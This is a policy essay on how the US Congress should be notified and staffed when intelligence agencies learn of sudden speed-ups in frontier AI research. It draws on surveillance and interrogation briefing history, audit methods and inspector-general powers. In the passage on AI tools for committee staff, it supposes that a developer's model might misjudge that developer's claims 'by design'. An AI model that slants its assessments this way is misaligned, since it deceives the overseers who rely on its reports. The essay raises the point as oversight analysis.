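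The FRONTIER Act would make one kind of government action more formal by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office explains that Congress would receive each order, along with reports every six months. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary renewed it based on a new finding. This would be the only federal power to restrict a model on those grounds. An agency could presumably still ask a developer to stop, as the NSA reportedly did over cryptography, and Congress would not receive the request. The model clause covers both orders and requests.

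### Approval in advance

O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, would give Congress the power to approve or reject certain government uses of AI, as well as notice of them. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", areas of government in which AI is most open to abuse, and ban AI from them by default. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. To use an AI system in one of these areas, the president would have to send Congress a specific proposal that describes the system, its test results, its safeguards and who may operate it. Congress would negotiate changes and then decide whether to pass an ordinary law allowing that one deployment. Officials who wilfully used an unapproved system, and vendors who knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

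Soldiers and civil servants can refuse unlawful orders, and the risk of prison or a damaged reputation gives them reason to. An obedient AI system faces neither risk, and a single system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. The Senate already confirms the people who run departments, so O'Keefe thinks Congress should also examine the AI systems that may come to do most of a department's work. General rules written in advance would not be enough, because developers make too many design choices for legislators to foresee. Judging one finished system is more manageable.

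O'Keefe concedes that a gridlocked, unpopular Congress is an odd choice for this job and could cripple the government's ability to use AI. His answer includes a new congressional office of AI experts. Congress would also approve narrow AI systems and all testing and development in advance, and could let agencies make routine improvements to an approved system without seeking approval again. That allowance is essential at the present pace, because if each new version needed its own law, agencies would always be running models that developers had long since replaced.

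Requiring approval from Congress works for deployments because the government decides when to deploy. It can hold a system back while Congress deliberates, and the delay protects people the system might harm. Approval doesn't work for incoming information. Once the NSA hears on day 0 that research has tripled in speed, there is nothing left to approve, and making agencies get permission before receiving such news would only keep the government as uninformed as Congress. Approval also takes the form of a law, which is normally public, while a confidential notice is meant to inform legislators without informing everyone else.

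Both mechanisms would apply if the NSA later wanted to use the developer's agents for domestic intelligence. Under O'Keefe's process, Congress would then receive a technical description of the system and its test results. But the agency could test the agents for months beforehand under the advance approval for development, and the description could leave out how fast the developer's research was moving, as could Deeks's AI determination. Without a separate duty to report the day-0 message, legislators might vote on the system without knowing how soon a far better one would replace it.

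## Choosing which legislators and staff are told

The model clause requires notice to "the committees" without defining them. Congress could limit notice to the Gang of Eight, include every member of the two intelligence committees, add the armed services and commerce committees, or create a joint committee on AI. It must also decide which staff may read a notice, because few legislators could judge the day-0 message on their own. A senator without technical help might not know to ask whether "tripled" referred to code, researchers' output or research itself.

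The executive has often preferred to tell very few people, as it did with two secret programmes that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 and are now well documented.

### Warrantless surveillance, 2001 to 2006

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept, without warrants, calls and emails between people in the United States and suspected members of al-Qaeda abroad. On 25 October, White House officials and the NSA's director, Michael Hayden, briefed four members of Congress, the top Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. The NSA counted 17 briefings before newspapers revealed the programme in December 2005. The emptywheel blog post *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008), which draws on the official list of briefings, dates the first one for the whole Gang of Eight to 10 March 2004. The administration wanted their support for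 continuing the programme, which James Comey, the deputy attorney general, had said was illegal.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on 17 July 2003 and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. In the letter, which Media Matters (2006) published, Rockefeller said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer. Because of the secrecy rules and "my inability to consult staff or counsel on my own", he felt unable to fully evaluate the activities discussed at the briefing, let alone endorse them. He kept a sealed copy of the letter in the committee's secure offices as a record.

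The Washington Times (2005) reported that when the letter became public, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said he was "puzzled" by it and disputed that Rockefeller had been powerless. Roberts had a point, since a vice chairman can object to the president or try to block funding. But Rockefeller first had to understand a programme that combined communications engineering with surveillance law, and he had nobody to ask.

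The full intelligence committees received their first briefing on 17 May 2006, the day before the Senate began hearings on Hayden's nomination to lead the CIA. The Lawrence Journal-World's *First congressional briefings on NSA surveillance given* reports that by then officials had held 30 briefings for 31 members, with never more than a dozen in the room. If 17 of those briefings came before the newspaper story, officials held about 13 in the five months after it, nearly as many as in the previous four years. Some of the 31 members probably learned of the programme from the press.

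The law did not clearly allow such narrow notice. In *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed of U.S. Intelligence*, a memo for members of Congress, Cumming (2006) concluded that the programme looked more like intelligence collection than covert action. In 1991 Congress had limited the Gang of Eight exception to covert action, so the executive apparently owed notice to both full committees. A drafter should therefore state in the law that the exception does not apply to AI notices, because an administration may otherwise use it even where it does not seem to apply.

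Secrecy also weakened the executive's own checks. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel who knew of the programme, and he wrote the opinions that supported it. His successors found what they considered serious factual and legal flaws in those opinions. Several senior officials nearly resigned over the dispute in March 2004.

### CIA interrogation, 2002 to 2006

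In August 2002 CIA interrogators waterboarded a detainee, Abu Zubaydah, and used other coercive techniques on him. The CIA first briefed members of Congress about it on 4 September. Its *Member Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques (EITs)* (2009) lists 18 briefings between that date and 6 September 2006, which reached 13 members. The Senate intelligence committee's *Timeline of CIA Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) records that committee members other than the chairman and vice chairman first heard about the programme on 6 September 2006. President Bush announced it publicly a few hours later. JURIST's *Documents reveal CIA briefed lawmakers on enhanced interrogation techniques* (2010) reported that the CIA briefed at least 68 members between 2001 and 2007, but that total includes the later sessions, which whole committees attended.

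The executive chose some of the 13 for political reasons. In the autumn of 2005, Congress was negotiating a ban on cruel treatment of detainees. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014), the Office of the Vice President directed the CIA to brief selected Republican senators to influence the negotiations. These senators, including Bill Frist, Ted Stevens and Thad Cochran, were not on the intelligence committee, and most of that committee's members had still not been officially told about the techniques. If an administration could choose who hears about an AI speed-up, it could tell only the legislators whose votes it hoped to change on a pending AI bill.

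Having staff in the room did not ensure that members got accurate or complete information. According to the CIA's records, two or three congressional aides attended each of the first ten interrogation briefings, so these members had help that Rockefeller lacked in the surveillance case. But the aides had no independent way to check what they heard. In March 2006 the CIA briefed five committee staff members, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later found that much of the information was inaccurate. For example, the briefers said the CIA kept questioning separate from coercive measures, but CIA records indicate that interrogators combined them. A week later the CIA's director briefed the full committee on detention but left out the interrogation techniques and the locations of the prisons.

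It also proved impossible to establish afterwards what members had heard. In 2009 Nancy Pelosi, who had attended the first briefing as the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, disagreed with the CIA about what was said there. The Los Angeles Times' *Leaders were told of CIA's methods* pointed out that the CIA's chart mentions the techniques used on Abu Zubaydah but does not list the ones the briefers described. The CIA had compiled the chart from its own memos and from notes of what people remembered. In a letter quoted in emptywheel's *CIA Lying to ABC about Torture Again ABC Reporting It Uncritically Again* (2009), the agency left it to Congress to decide whether this was "an accurate summary of what actually happened". At least one entry looks wrong, since it places Porter Goss among the House members at a briefing on 8 March 2005, when he had been running the CIA for months.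 Notes taken at the time and kept in Congress's own files might have settled such questions.

Those files also need to be stored where the agency can't access them. Senate staff investigating the programme read the documents at a CIA facility, and CIA personnel removed about 920 of them in 2010. In January 2014 the CIA's director, John Brennan, told the committee's leaders that the agency had searched the committee's computers there. He apologised in July, after the CIA's inspector general found that employees had acted improperly.

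### The defence of narrow briefings

Officials defended the surveillance briefings on both legal and security grounds. Moschella (2006), in *Wartime Executive Power And The National Security Agency's Surveillance Authority*, wrote for the Justice Department that the executive had followed the notice law by briefing "certain Members" of the intelligence committees. He added that openly revealing how the programme worked could help terrorists to evade it. Cheney argued that the programme had helped to prevent attacks, and CBS News quoted him as saying "it's not an accident that we haven't been hit in four years". These are good reasons not to publish operational details, but they don't explain why the other members of the intelligence committees, which handle secrets every week, could not hear them.

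A better defence of Gang of Eight notices, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to their supporters, is that a few senior members can represent Congress without endangering an operation. These members can take concerns directly to the president and work through the appropriations process to cut off money. Critics reply that they can't take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues.

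How much a narrow briefing protects a secret depends on how many people already know it. Suppose each of *n* people has the same small chance *p* of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table sets *p* at 0.1%. It compares a small operation known to 10 officials with a research speed-up known to 300 people at a developer and its government contacts. The two intelligence committees have about 40 members in total, and the table adds ten staff. The armed services and commerce committees have about 165 more members.

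| Who in Congress hears | Chance of a leak if 10 others know | Chance of a leak if 300 others know |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | 26% |
| Gang of Eight | 2% | 27% |
| Full intelligence committees and ten staff | 6% | 30% |
| The same, plus all members of the armed services and commerce committees | 20% | 40% |

Telling the full intelligence committees makes a leak about the small operation roughly six times as likely, but it raises the chance of a leak about the speed-up by only four percentage points. The assumed figure of 300 may well be too low, since Anthropic's employees were using emoji to vote on their own speed-up.

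The calculation is only illustrative, because people don't all leak at the same rate. Legislators talk to reporters daily and are obvious targets for foreign spies. But executive-branch officials leak too. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, was one of the people who revealed the surveillance programme to the press. The harm from a leak also varies. A rival that learns that a developer's research has tripled in speed still doesn't know how to achieve the same speedup, whereas a description of a new attack on encryption might be enough to carry it out. A notice should therefore separate the main fact, which every committee member can have, from technical details that only a few people need.

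### Four possible audiences

| Recipients | Risk of a leak | Chance that someone understands the notice | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang of Eight | Lowest | Low if they can't consult staff | Object to the president, or change the timing of bills |
| Full intelligence committees | Slightly higher for widely known facts, much higher for closely held ones | Fair, and good if they hire engineers | Hold closed hearings, demand documents and change agency budgets |
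| Armed services and commerce committees as well | Highest | Mixed, with more knowledge of the industry but fewer suitable clearances | Write AI bills and oversee the Defense and Commerce departments |
| New joint committee on AI | Similar to the intelligence committees | Best, once it has staff | Depends on whether Congress lets it write bills |

The Gang of Eight's strongest means of influencing covert action hardly applies to AI briefings. The CIA usually pays for a new covert action from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year, so the eight can urge the committees not to refill it. But a private developer pays for its own research. To respond to a tripling in the speed of AI progress, Congress would probably have to pass a law, and the eight would have to ask several hundred colleagues to vote for it without explaining why it was urgent.

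It is also unclear who may allow more people to be told. When Congress created the exception in 1980, its sponsors expected the eight members to decide when to tell the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules. In 2009 the House intelligence committee voted to give the committees, not the president, the power to limit who is briefed. President Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and the House accepted a milder Senate version that kept the exception.

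For matters other than covert action, the custom is to tell an even smaller group, the intelligence committees' four senior members, known as the "Four Corners". General Rudd briefed the Senate half of this group, Warner and Cotton, on Mythos in spring 2026. The day-0 news might well go no further under existing practice.

Full intelligence committees are the best main audience. They already have secure rooms and experienced staff, and they oversee the NSA. But other committees write most AI legislation and oversee CAISI. Including every member of the armed services and commerce committees would considerably increase the risk, but telling only their chairs and senior minority members would add just eight people. Those eight could at least stop their committees from passing a bill based on outdated information about the technology.

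Writing in Just Security, Deeks suggested a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence with a subcommittee on national security and a permanent staff, which could act as an in-house think tank. A joint committee would suit a subject that now falls between several committees. Congress set a precedent in 1946 when it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Cumming notes that the phrase "fully and currently informed" in today's intelligence law comes from that year's atomic energy law. Unlike most joint committees, the atomic energy committee could send bills to both chambers. Critics came to see it as too close to the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

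A joint committee on AI could become dependent on the developers in the same way, since they would supply most of its information and perhaps much of its staff. Existing committees would also resist losing authority to it. Congress should not delay a notice law until it settles that dispute. The law could name a joint committee as an additional recipient if Congress ever creates one.

### How staff get access now

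Members of Congress don't need security clearances, but staff in both chambers generally do, and they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. House members and employees must swear an oath not to disclose classified information. The Senate has no equivalent oath for senators.

The highest ordinary classification level is Top Secret. Some secrets about intelligence sources and methods are further restricted as Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which requires separate access. NSA material is often SCI, so a legislator whose aides lack that access may have no aide to consult about an NSA notice.

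The chambers set different limits, which the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes:

| | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared personal staff per member | Two | Two, plus one for members of certain committees |
| SCI access for personal staff | Not allowed | One aide per senator may apply |
| Who asks for a personal aide's clearance | The House member | The senator |
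| Who decides which committee jobs need a clearance | The committee chair | The committee chair |
| Exceptions | No interim clearances | A party leader may waive the limits on numbers |

The Senate's rule on SCI dates only from November 2021, when Schumer announced that every senator could name one aide to apply for access (First Branch Forecast's *Senate Personal Offices Now Allowed a Staffer With TS/SCI Clearance* (2021)). In April 2019, only 37 senators had an aide with that access, according to the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group (cited in The Hill's *Senators' personal office staffers to get top security clearance*).

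The House has not done the same. During the 2019 impeachment inquiry, ordinary members of its intelligence committee probably had no personal aide they could discuss the most sensitive material with, according to Roll Call's *Staff security clearances may vex House Intelligence members* (2019). They could turn to committee staff, but the chair decides which of those jobs need clearances and must request each clearance. A minority member who distrusts the chair may therefore want an adviser whose access does not depend on the chair.

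Even someone with a clearance can see a particular secret only if the body that holds it decides they need to know it. The agency makes that decision first, and once a committee has the information, the committee's own rules apply. On the House intelligence committee, the chair consults the senior minority member before letting House members from outside the committee see classified material. The committee can refuse or allow only a briefing, and it can decide whether the member may bring cleared staff or take notes. The executive may also ask it to limit access. The House Armed Services Committee is more open, and its rules aim to ensure access for any House member who asks and has a need to know.

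Several proposals would change the House system. In March the American Governance Institute, an advocacy group, asked appropriators to let each House member name one aide to apply for SCI access (AGI, 2026). It argued that this would add no processing cost, because the background investigation is the same as for Top Secret. A pending House resolution, H.Res. 46, would exempt some military personnel from the limit of two cleared aides. Representative Pat Fallon introduced another resolution on 30 April. According to congress.wiki's *STOP Resolution* (2026), it would cut off classified access for members and staff who do not complete counterintelligence training in each Congress.

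The wait for a security clearance matters more for AI than any of these limits. AGI reports that congressional staff can wait a year or more, though the House publishes no figures that outsiders could use to check this. If a committee hired its first AI engineer on day 0, the engineer might not be able to read the notice until about day 365. By then the developer would have done as much research as it used to do in three years.

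### The British committee's right to information

In the United Kingdom, the prime minister nominates the nine members of the Intelligence and Security Committee from both houses of Parliament, and Parliament appoints them. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the intelligence agencies must give the committee the information it requests unless a secretary of state refuses, and an agency head cannot make that decision alone.

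The Act lets a minister withhold information on two grounds. The first is that the information is "sensitive" and national security requires withholding it. The Act limits "sensitive" information to sources, methods, particular operations, and material from a foreign government that objects to disclosure. The second ground is much vaguer and covers anything the minister could properly refuse to give an ordinary parliamentary committee.

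An American drafter could usefully borrow the rule that any refusal must come from a named politician, on grounds listed in the law. But the British committee has a right only to information it requests, so the same right would not help a committee that had never heard of the day-0 message. The British committee's independence is also limited. In 2025 it complained that its staff belonged to the Cabinet Office, part of which it oversees.

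### Technical staff, notes and direct questions

These paragraphs would complete the list of recipients and give them some means of understanding what they receive:

> (k) "The committees" means all members of the congressional intelligence committees. The official shall send the main facts of each notice on the same day to the chair and ranking minority member of the armed services and commerce committees of each chamber. The limits on notice of covert action do not apply to these notices.
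>
> (l) The president may restrict any detail that would help a reader carry out an attack or identify a secret intelligence source. Only the chairs, ranking minority members and technical staff of the intelligence committees may then see it. The president shall give written reasons, and the restriction ends after 30 days unless the president renews it. A restriction may never cover the existence, general nature or size of an advance.
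>
> (m) Each intelligence committee shall employ at least four technical experts. The chair shall choose two and the ranking minority member two. The chair shall request clearances and SCI access for all four, and the executive shall decide each request within 90 days.
>
> (n) These experts may read every notice and attend every briefing on it. The experts and committee members may take notes and keep them in storage and on computers that the committee controls.
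>
> (o) The committees may question a developer's employees about a notice without an agency official present.
>
> (p) Receiving a notice does not restrict what a member may say about information from other sources.

Each party should have two experts on each committee, eight in all. A party with only one would have no help whenever that person was ill or changed jobs, and a notice may arrive over a weekend. The minority should choose its own experts because the chair now controls committee clearances and could otherwise fill every post with people the minority doesn't trust. The duty to hire should take effect some months before the duty to notify, so that the experts have their clearances when the first notice arrives.

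In the day-0 case, an expert could call one of the developer's engineers on day 4, the day after the first notice is due, and ask what "tripled" refers to, how the company measured it, and whether it expects the rise to continue. An NSA official who heard the claim in a meeting might not know the answers. Developers would probably often cooperate, as two did with House staff in April, and the committees could issue a subpoena if a developer refused. An engineer might still be guarded, particularly with a company lawyer listening, so the expert should also ask for the underlying measurements.

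The president might object that the executive should decide which aides may attend. Paragraph (m) partly addresses this, because the executive still investigates the experts and may refuse a clearance. It does lose the power to exclude a cleared expert from a particular briefing, which is how Rockefeller came to be briefed alone.

Paragraph (p) deals with a less obvious drawback of being briefed, which is that members may have to stay quiet afterwards. *Bush Admin To Brief Lawmakers on NSA* (Democracy Now!, 2006) quotes a senior Republican aide who spoke to the Los Angeles Times that May, as the White House prepared to brief the full committees on surveillance. The aide saw it as one attraction of the briefings that once members knew about the programme, "they are obligated to be quiet". Pelosi took a similar view of the interrogation briefings, telling The Christian Science Monitor (2009)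 that a member who has been briefed cannot share the information with anyone. A senator who had been warning publicly about faster AI research might have to stop after receiving a notice. Paragraph (p) would let the senator go on citing public evidence, but not confirm that the secret notice supported it. That limit will be hard to keep to in a live interview.

### Where more expertise could come from

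Eight experts can interpret a notice, but they can't test a frontier model or investigate every developer's methods. O'Keefe proposes a larger Congressional AI Research Office to assess the government's AI deployments. Most of its experts would work for either the majority or the minority, and a smaller group would serve both. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be protected. The office would have staff with security clearances and secure computers, and members could try prototype systems there. O'Keefe wants Congress to control the office completely, and warns against depending on CAISI because it is part of the executive branch.

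Such an office would be well suited to examining the evidence behind a notice. It could rerun a developer's benchmark, for example, or check whether a rise in code output had produced better models. If it were divided by party, each side might interpret the evidence to suit its own bill. The shared staff should therefore write the first factual assessment, and the party experts could then argue about what to do. The office would also take time to build, and its engineers would face the same wait for clearances. O'Keefe himself doubts that it would be enough to rouse Congress from its "current slumber".

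The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, already has technologists and cleared staff. Its studies usually take months, which is too slow for a first notice. It also can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. GAO would be more useful for preparation. It could write a guide to the different measures of research speed before any notice arrives, and lend the committees cleared experts while their own applicants wait for clearance.

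AI tools could help the staff read more. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that general-purpose AI could let Congress question large, technical government records at much lower cost and reveal the assumptions behind an agency's conclusions. He notes that federal agencies have already reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, so overseers without such tools may fall further behind. The tools would be most useful for the 90-day reports, which could run to thousands of pages of test results. They would help less with the day-0 message, which may be one sentence long, because the difficulty there is finding out what the developer meant.

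The committees would have to run these tools on classified computers that no agency could search. They would also have to choose a supplier, and the best models come from the same few companies that the notices will be about. A model from the developer in the day-0 case might produce wrong assessments of that developer's claims, by accident or by design, and the staff would have trouble telling. Using models from two competing developers would reduce the risk, provided neither company could see the committee's questions.

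## Auditing the notices and enforcing the duty

Even the best technical staff can only read the notices that arrive. If an NSA official learns that a developer's research has tripled in speed and files nothing, the committees can't distinguish that from a week with nothing to report. Somebody outside the official's chain of command needs a way to detect the failure to file, and the law has to penalize it.

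### An audit in five steps

Paragraph (e) of the model clause already requires a dated record of every briefing. An auditor needs those records in one log that lists the date, the people involved, the subject in a sentence, and whether the agency sent a notice. If it didn't, the official who decided should record the reason. Everyone involved should be able to see the entry, so that an analyst who remembers hearing the word "tripled" on a call can check whether somebody logged the call as a routine update.

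An official who wants to hide a briefing can leave it out of the log, so the auditor also needs a list that the agency doesn't control. The developer can compile one from its calendars, emails and visitor records. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the NSA's log for one quarter shows 180 contacts with a developer, the developer's list shows 150, and 135 appear on both. Together the lists contain 195 different contacts. The auditor can also estimate how many are on neither list. The developer recorded 135 of the NSA's 180 contacts, or three-quarters. If it also recorded three-quarters of the contacts that the NSA left out, its 150 entries are three-quarters of the true total, so the total is 200 and about five contacts are missing from both lists.

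This method assumes the two sides forget things independently. If they agreed to keep a conversation off the record, the true number would be higher.

**The auditor compares the log with the notices.** For each contact the agency says it reported, the auditor checks whether and when the committees received the notice. This is clerical work that takes days. It finds late and lost notices, but not a major advance that somebody wrongly marked as minor.

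The auditor draws a random sample of the contacts marked "not reportable" and reads the meeting notes, slides and emails behind them. The auditor can also check model-access records, which show who at the agency used an unreleased model and when. Computers create these records automatically, so they are harder to leave out than a note of a meeting. If a model appears in them but not on the agency's 90-day list, the auditor has found an omission without having to judge what counts as major.

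The auditor interviews agency staff and the developer's engineers separately and asks what the most important thing the company disclosed that quarter was. The auditor should pick the names from access records and visitor lists, because a director who picked them could leave out someone who received the disclosure.

The auditor should send the report to the committees and the agency head on the same day, so the agency can't hold it back for months while preparing comments. The report should give the number of records checked, the omissions found and any records the agency refused to hand over.

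### How much a sample can find

Suppose that in one quarter the NSA marks 400 contacts as not reportable and is wrong about some of them. These numbers are invented too. If *N* is the number of contacts, *K* the number wrongly marked and *n* the size of the sample, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrongly marked contact is

1 − C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

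| Contacts wrongly marked, out of 400 | Sample of 50 | Sample of 100 | Sample of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0.25%) | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 (0.5%) | 23% | 44% | 75% |
| 8 (2%) | 66% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 20 (5%) | 94% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

A sample of 100 records will usually expose an agency that often fails to report. If each record takes two hours to read, two auditors could finish in two and a half weeks. But these figures hold only if the auditors recognise every omission they read. If they recognised only half, their chance of catching at least one of the eight omissions would fall from 90% to about 66%.

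The first row is the worrying one, because the day-0 message might be the only important thing the agency hid all quarter, and a sample of 100 would miss it three times out of four. So the auditor should also read every record of a contact that involved the agency's director or the developer's research leaders, since news of a tripling is likely to pass through them. The auditor would then use the random sample mainly to check whether important news also arrives at lower levels.

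### The FBI audit of 2007

National security letters let the FBI demand telephone, bank and credit records from companies without a judge's approval. When Congress renewed the Patriot Act on 9 March 2006, it ordered the Justice Department's inspector general, Glenn Fine, to review how the FBI used them. Fine published *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* exactly a year later.

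Fine's staff visited four field offices and read 77 case files, which contained 293 letters from 2003 to 2005. In 17 of the files they found 22 possible violations that the FBI had neither identified nor reported. The entire FBI had identified only 26 in those three years. The auditors also found about 17% more letters in the files than in the database the FBI used to prepare its reports to Congress. Congress had been getting figures that were too low, and nobody could have known this by reading the reports.

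The worst discovery was that FBI staff had gone outside the official process and sent telephone companies at least 739 "exigent letters". In these, staff asked for records immediately and often promised that proper legal papers would follow. In some cases there was no emergency. Checking only the log of national security letters would have missed all of these requests. The equivalent for AI is an official phoning a developer and informally hinting that it should pause.

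So an audit ordered by Congress can work, even inside a secretive agency. But this one took a year, and by then some of the letters were four years old. An inspector general with a team already in place could do it much faster. If the audit ran every 90 days and the report followed within 30, an omission would be reported 30 to 120 days after it happened. That is too slow to replace a notice, but fast enough to worry an official thinking of withholding one.

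Financial audits have a poorer record. Congress has required intelligence agencies to produce audited financial statements since 2014, and only one has earned a clean result, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill*. Auditors can find the same fault every year if the people responsible face no consequences.

### What the inspectors general can reach

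Four inspectors general could each see part of the exchange between developers and the government.

| Inspector general | Covers | Can demand a company's documents | Can compel company staff to testify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence community | Programmes under the director of national intelligence | Yes | No |
| NSA | The NSA | Yes | No |
| Defense Department | The whole department, including the NSA | Yes | Yes |
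| Commerce Department | CAISI and the rest of the department | Yes | No |

Any of them can subpoena a private company for documents necessary to the office's own work and can ask a court to enforce the subpoena. None has general authority over White House staff. The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* limits the intelligence community's inspector general to activities "within the responsibility and authority" of the director of national intelligence. That excludes CAISI's own testing and a call from a White House aide to a developer.

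A statute could work around the White House gap by letting the auditor demand the developer's record of its contacts with every federal official. The president might still object, but the auditor would be requesting a company's records rather than the papers of the president's advisers.

Agency heads can also stop some audits. The director of national intelligence may block an audit to protect vital national-security interests, but must give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days. The CIA's director can also forbid an audit or a subpoena by the CIA's inspector general, according to the statute on GovInfo, and the defense secretary can halt some audits by the department's inspector general on intelligence matters. An AI notice law should exempt its own audit from these powers, because otherwise an official who had hidden a briefing could block the search for it.

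The more common obstacle is delay, which Christopher Fox, the intelligence community's inspector general, described to the House intelligence committee in June 2026. The law gives his office direct access to information, people and facilities, and agencies cannot refuse solely because something is classified. But Fox (2026) wrote in *Statement for the Record* that the agencies control their own systems and records, and that their tactics can stretch an investigation of weeks into months or years. He wrote, "Without enforcement, however, the law is merely ornamental." In one case the office waited 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before it could interview a contractor who had searched 159 people's security files without permission. In another, involving a former senior official, investigators could not compel testimony and held their first interview more than three years after opening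 the case.

Fox was asking for more power, and these cases concerned individual misconduct, which takes longer to investigate than a missing notice. But he also described a failure to hand over information. In January 2026 his investigator asked another agency's inspector general whether it had reviewed a certain matter. That office replied that it was unaware of any "responsive documents", although its own review was eight days old. If one inspector general can get that answer from another, an auditor shouldn't rely on asking an agency for its AI briefings.

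### Dismissals and lost access

Fine could finish the 2007 review because nobody removed him or cut off his access. Inspectors general today have less reason to count on keeping their jobs or their access. President Trump dismissed 17 of them in early 2025 and at least four more since, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group. One was Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general and previously the NSA's, who discussed the firings in the podcast *Trump Admin Attacks on Inspectors General with Cristin Dorgelo and Rob Storch* (McBrien, Dorgelo and colleagues, 2025). Legis1 reports that the chair of the inspectors general's council said at the time that the council did not believe the dismissals were lawful. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons, but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued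 because Trump could have given the notice and dismissed them again.

The rule for the intelligence community's inspector general is similar. Under the U.S. Code (2019), only the president can remove the inspector general, and the president must send the intelligence committees written reasons 30 days beforehand. This gives Congress warning but doesn't prevent the removal.

An inspector general who stays in office can also lose access to records. In March 2026 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general wrote to Congress about this problem. Public Citizen, citing his letter, lists databases the department had closed to him, including one for managing counterintelligence information. Losing the model-access records would damage an AI audit about as much as losing the auditor.

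A House bill would go further and abolish the council, whose duties include investigating complaints against inspectors general. The bill's supporters cite a Government Accountability Office report that the council often missed requirements in those investigations, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*. The House Oversight Committee approved the bill in September. The bill would give the White House oversight of inspectors general, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026). Even if the council's failings are real, this remedy would let the White House supervise the people who audit its own agencies.

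Fox took office in October 2025 and has publicly criticised the agencies he oversees, so these offices can still provide oversight. But a notice law should not depend on one of them alone. If the post falls vacant or the audit is late, the audit should pass to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The statute would have to give GAO the same access, including a right to sue for the intelligence records now closed to it.

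### Whistleblowers inside the agencies

If an agency hides a single briefing, the person most likely to expose it may be someone who was in the room on day 0. An NSA employee can take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence community's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the director of national intelligence has seven more days to send it to the intelligence committees. If an analyst sees on day 20 that nobody has reported the tripling and complains that day, Congress should hear by day 41.

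In 2019 the same procedure broke down. On 12 August a whistleblower complained about President Trump's telephone call with the president of Ukraine. Michael Atkinson, then inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent and after 14 days passed it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, who did not forward it. Justice Department lawyers had advised that the complaint was not legally an urgent concern, because it was about the president, not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. The committees learned of the complaint only because Atkinson told them it existed, without revealing its contents. The chairman of the House intelligence committee then subpoenaed Maguire, as POGO's *Confrontation over Intelligence Whistleblower Complaint Shows Laws Falling Short* recounts. Congress received the complaint on 25 September, 44 days after the whistleblower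 filed it and 23 days after the legal deadline. Trump removed Atkinson the following April.

The argument that held up the 2019 complaint about Ukraine would be even more effective against a complaint about AI. It is doubtful whether an unreported briefing from an American company concerns an "intelligence activity", and a complaint that White House staff had secretly asked for a pause would face the same objection. The notice law should therefore state that a wilful failure to notify is an urgent concern, and let the inspector general alone decide whether a complaint qualifies.

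The channel is also slow and little used. Fox's office received 52 urgent-concern complaints in five fiscal years, and he found systemic delays in how it had handled them. People who pass on awkward information have reason to be nervous. Fox described an agency whose security office investigated only the people who had first handled an allegation about one of its employees. The agency's officials later admitted to his team that they had known they lacked the authority to investigate another agency's staff on their own.

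### The fiscal 2027 intelligence bills

Congress passes an intelligence authorization act in most years, and both chambers' versions for fiscal 2027 would change these rules. Employees must currently wait for security instructions before they take a rejected complaint to the committees themselves. Section 306 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), S. 4615, would let them go ahead if they had received none after seven days. In the example above, if the inspector general rejected the analyst's complaint on day 34 and the analyst gave notice that day, the analyst could approach the committees after day 41.

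Section 306 seems to leave a gap for NSA employees. It amends the laws on the intelligence community's and the CIA's inspectors general, but not the separate law under which an NSA employee complains to the NSA's own inspector general. An analyst who went to that office, the natural choice, could still wait indefinitely.

Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, proposed wider whistleblower protections, which the committee rejected by nine votes to eight. In the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Wyden welcomed section 306 but objected that the bill does nothing for people who fear retaliation and don't want the directors to see their complaints. That fear would be reasonable in the day-0 case, where the director may be the person who decided not to report. Section 608 might help a little, since it would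 require an agency's top lawyer to tell the committees about any criminal referral of a current or former employee.

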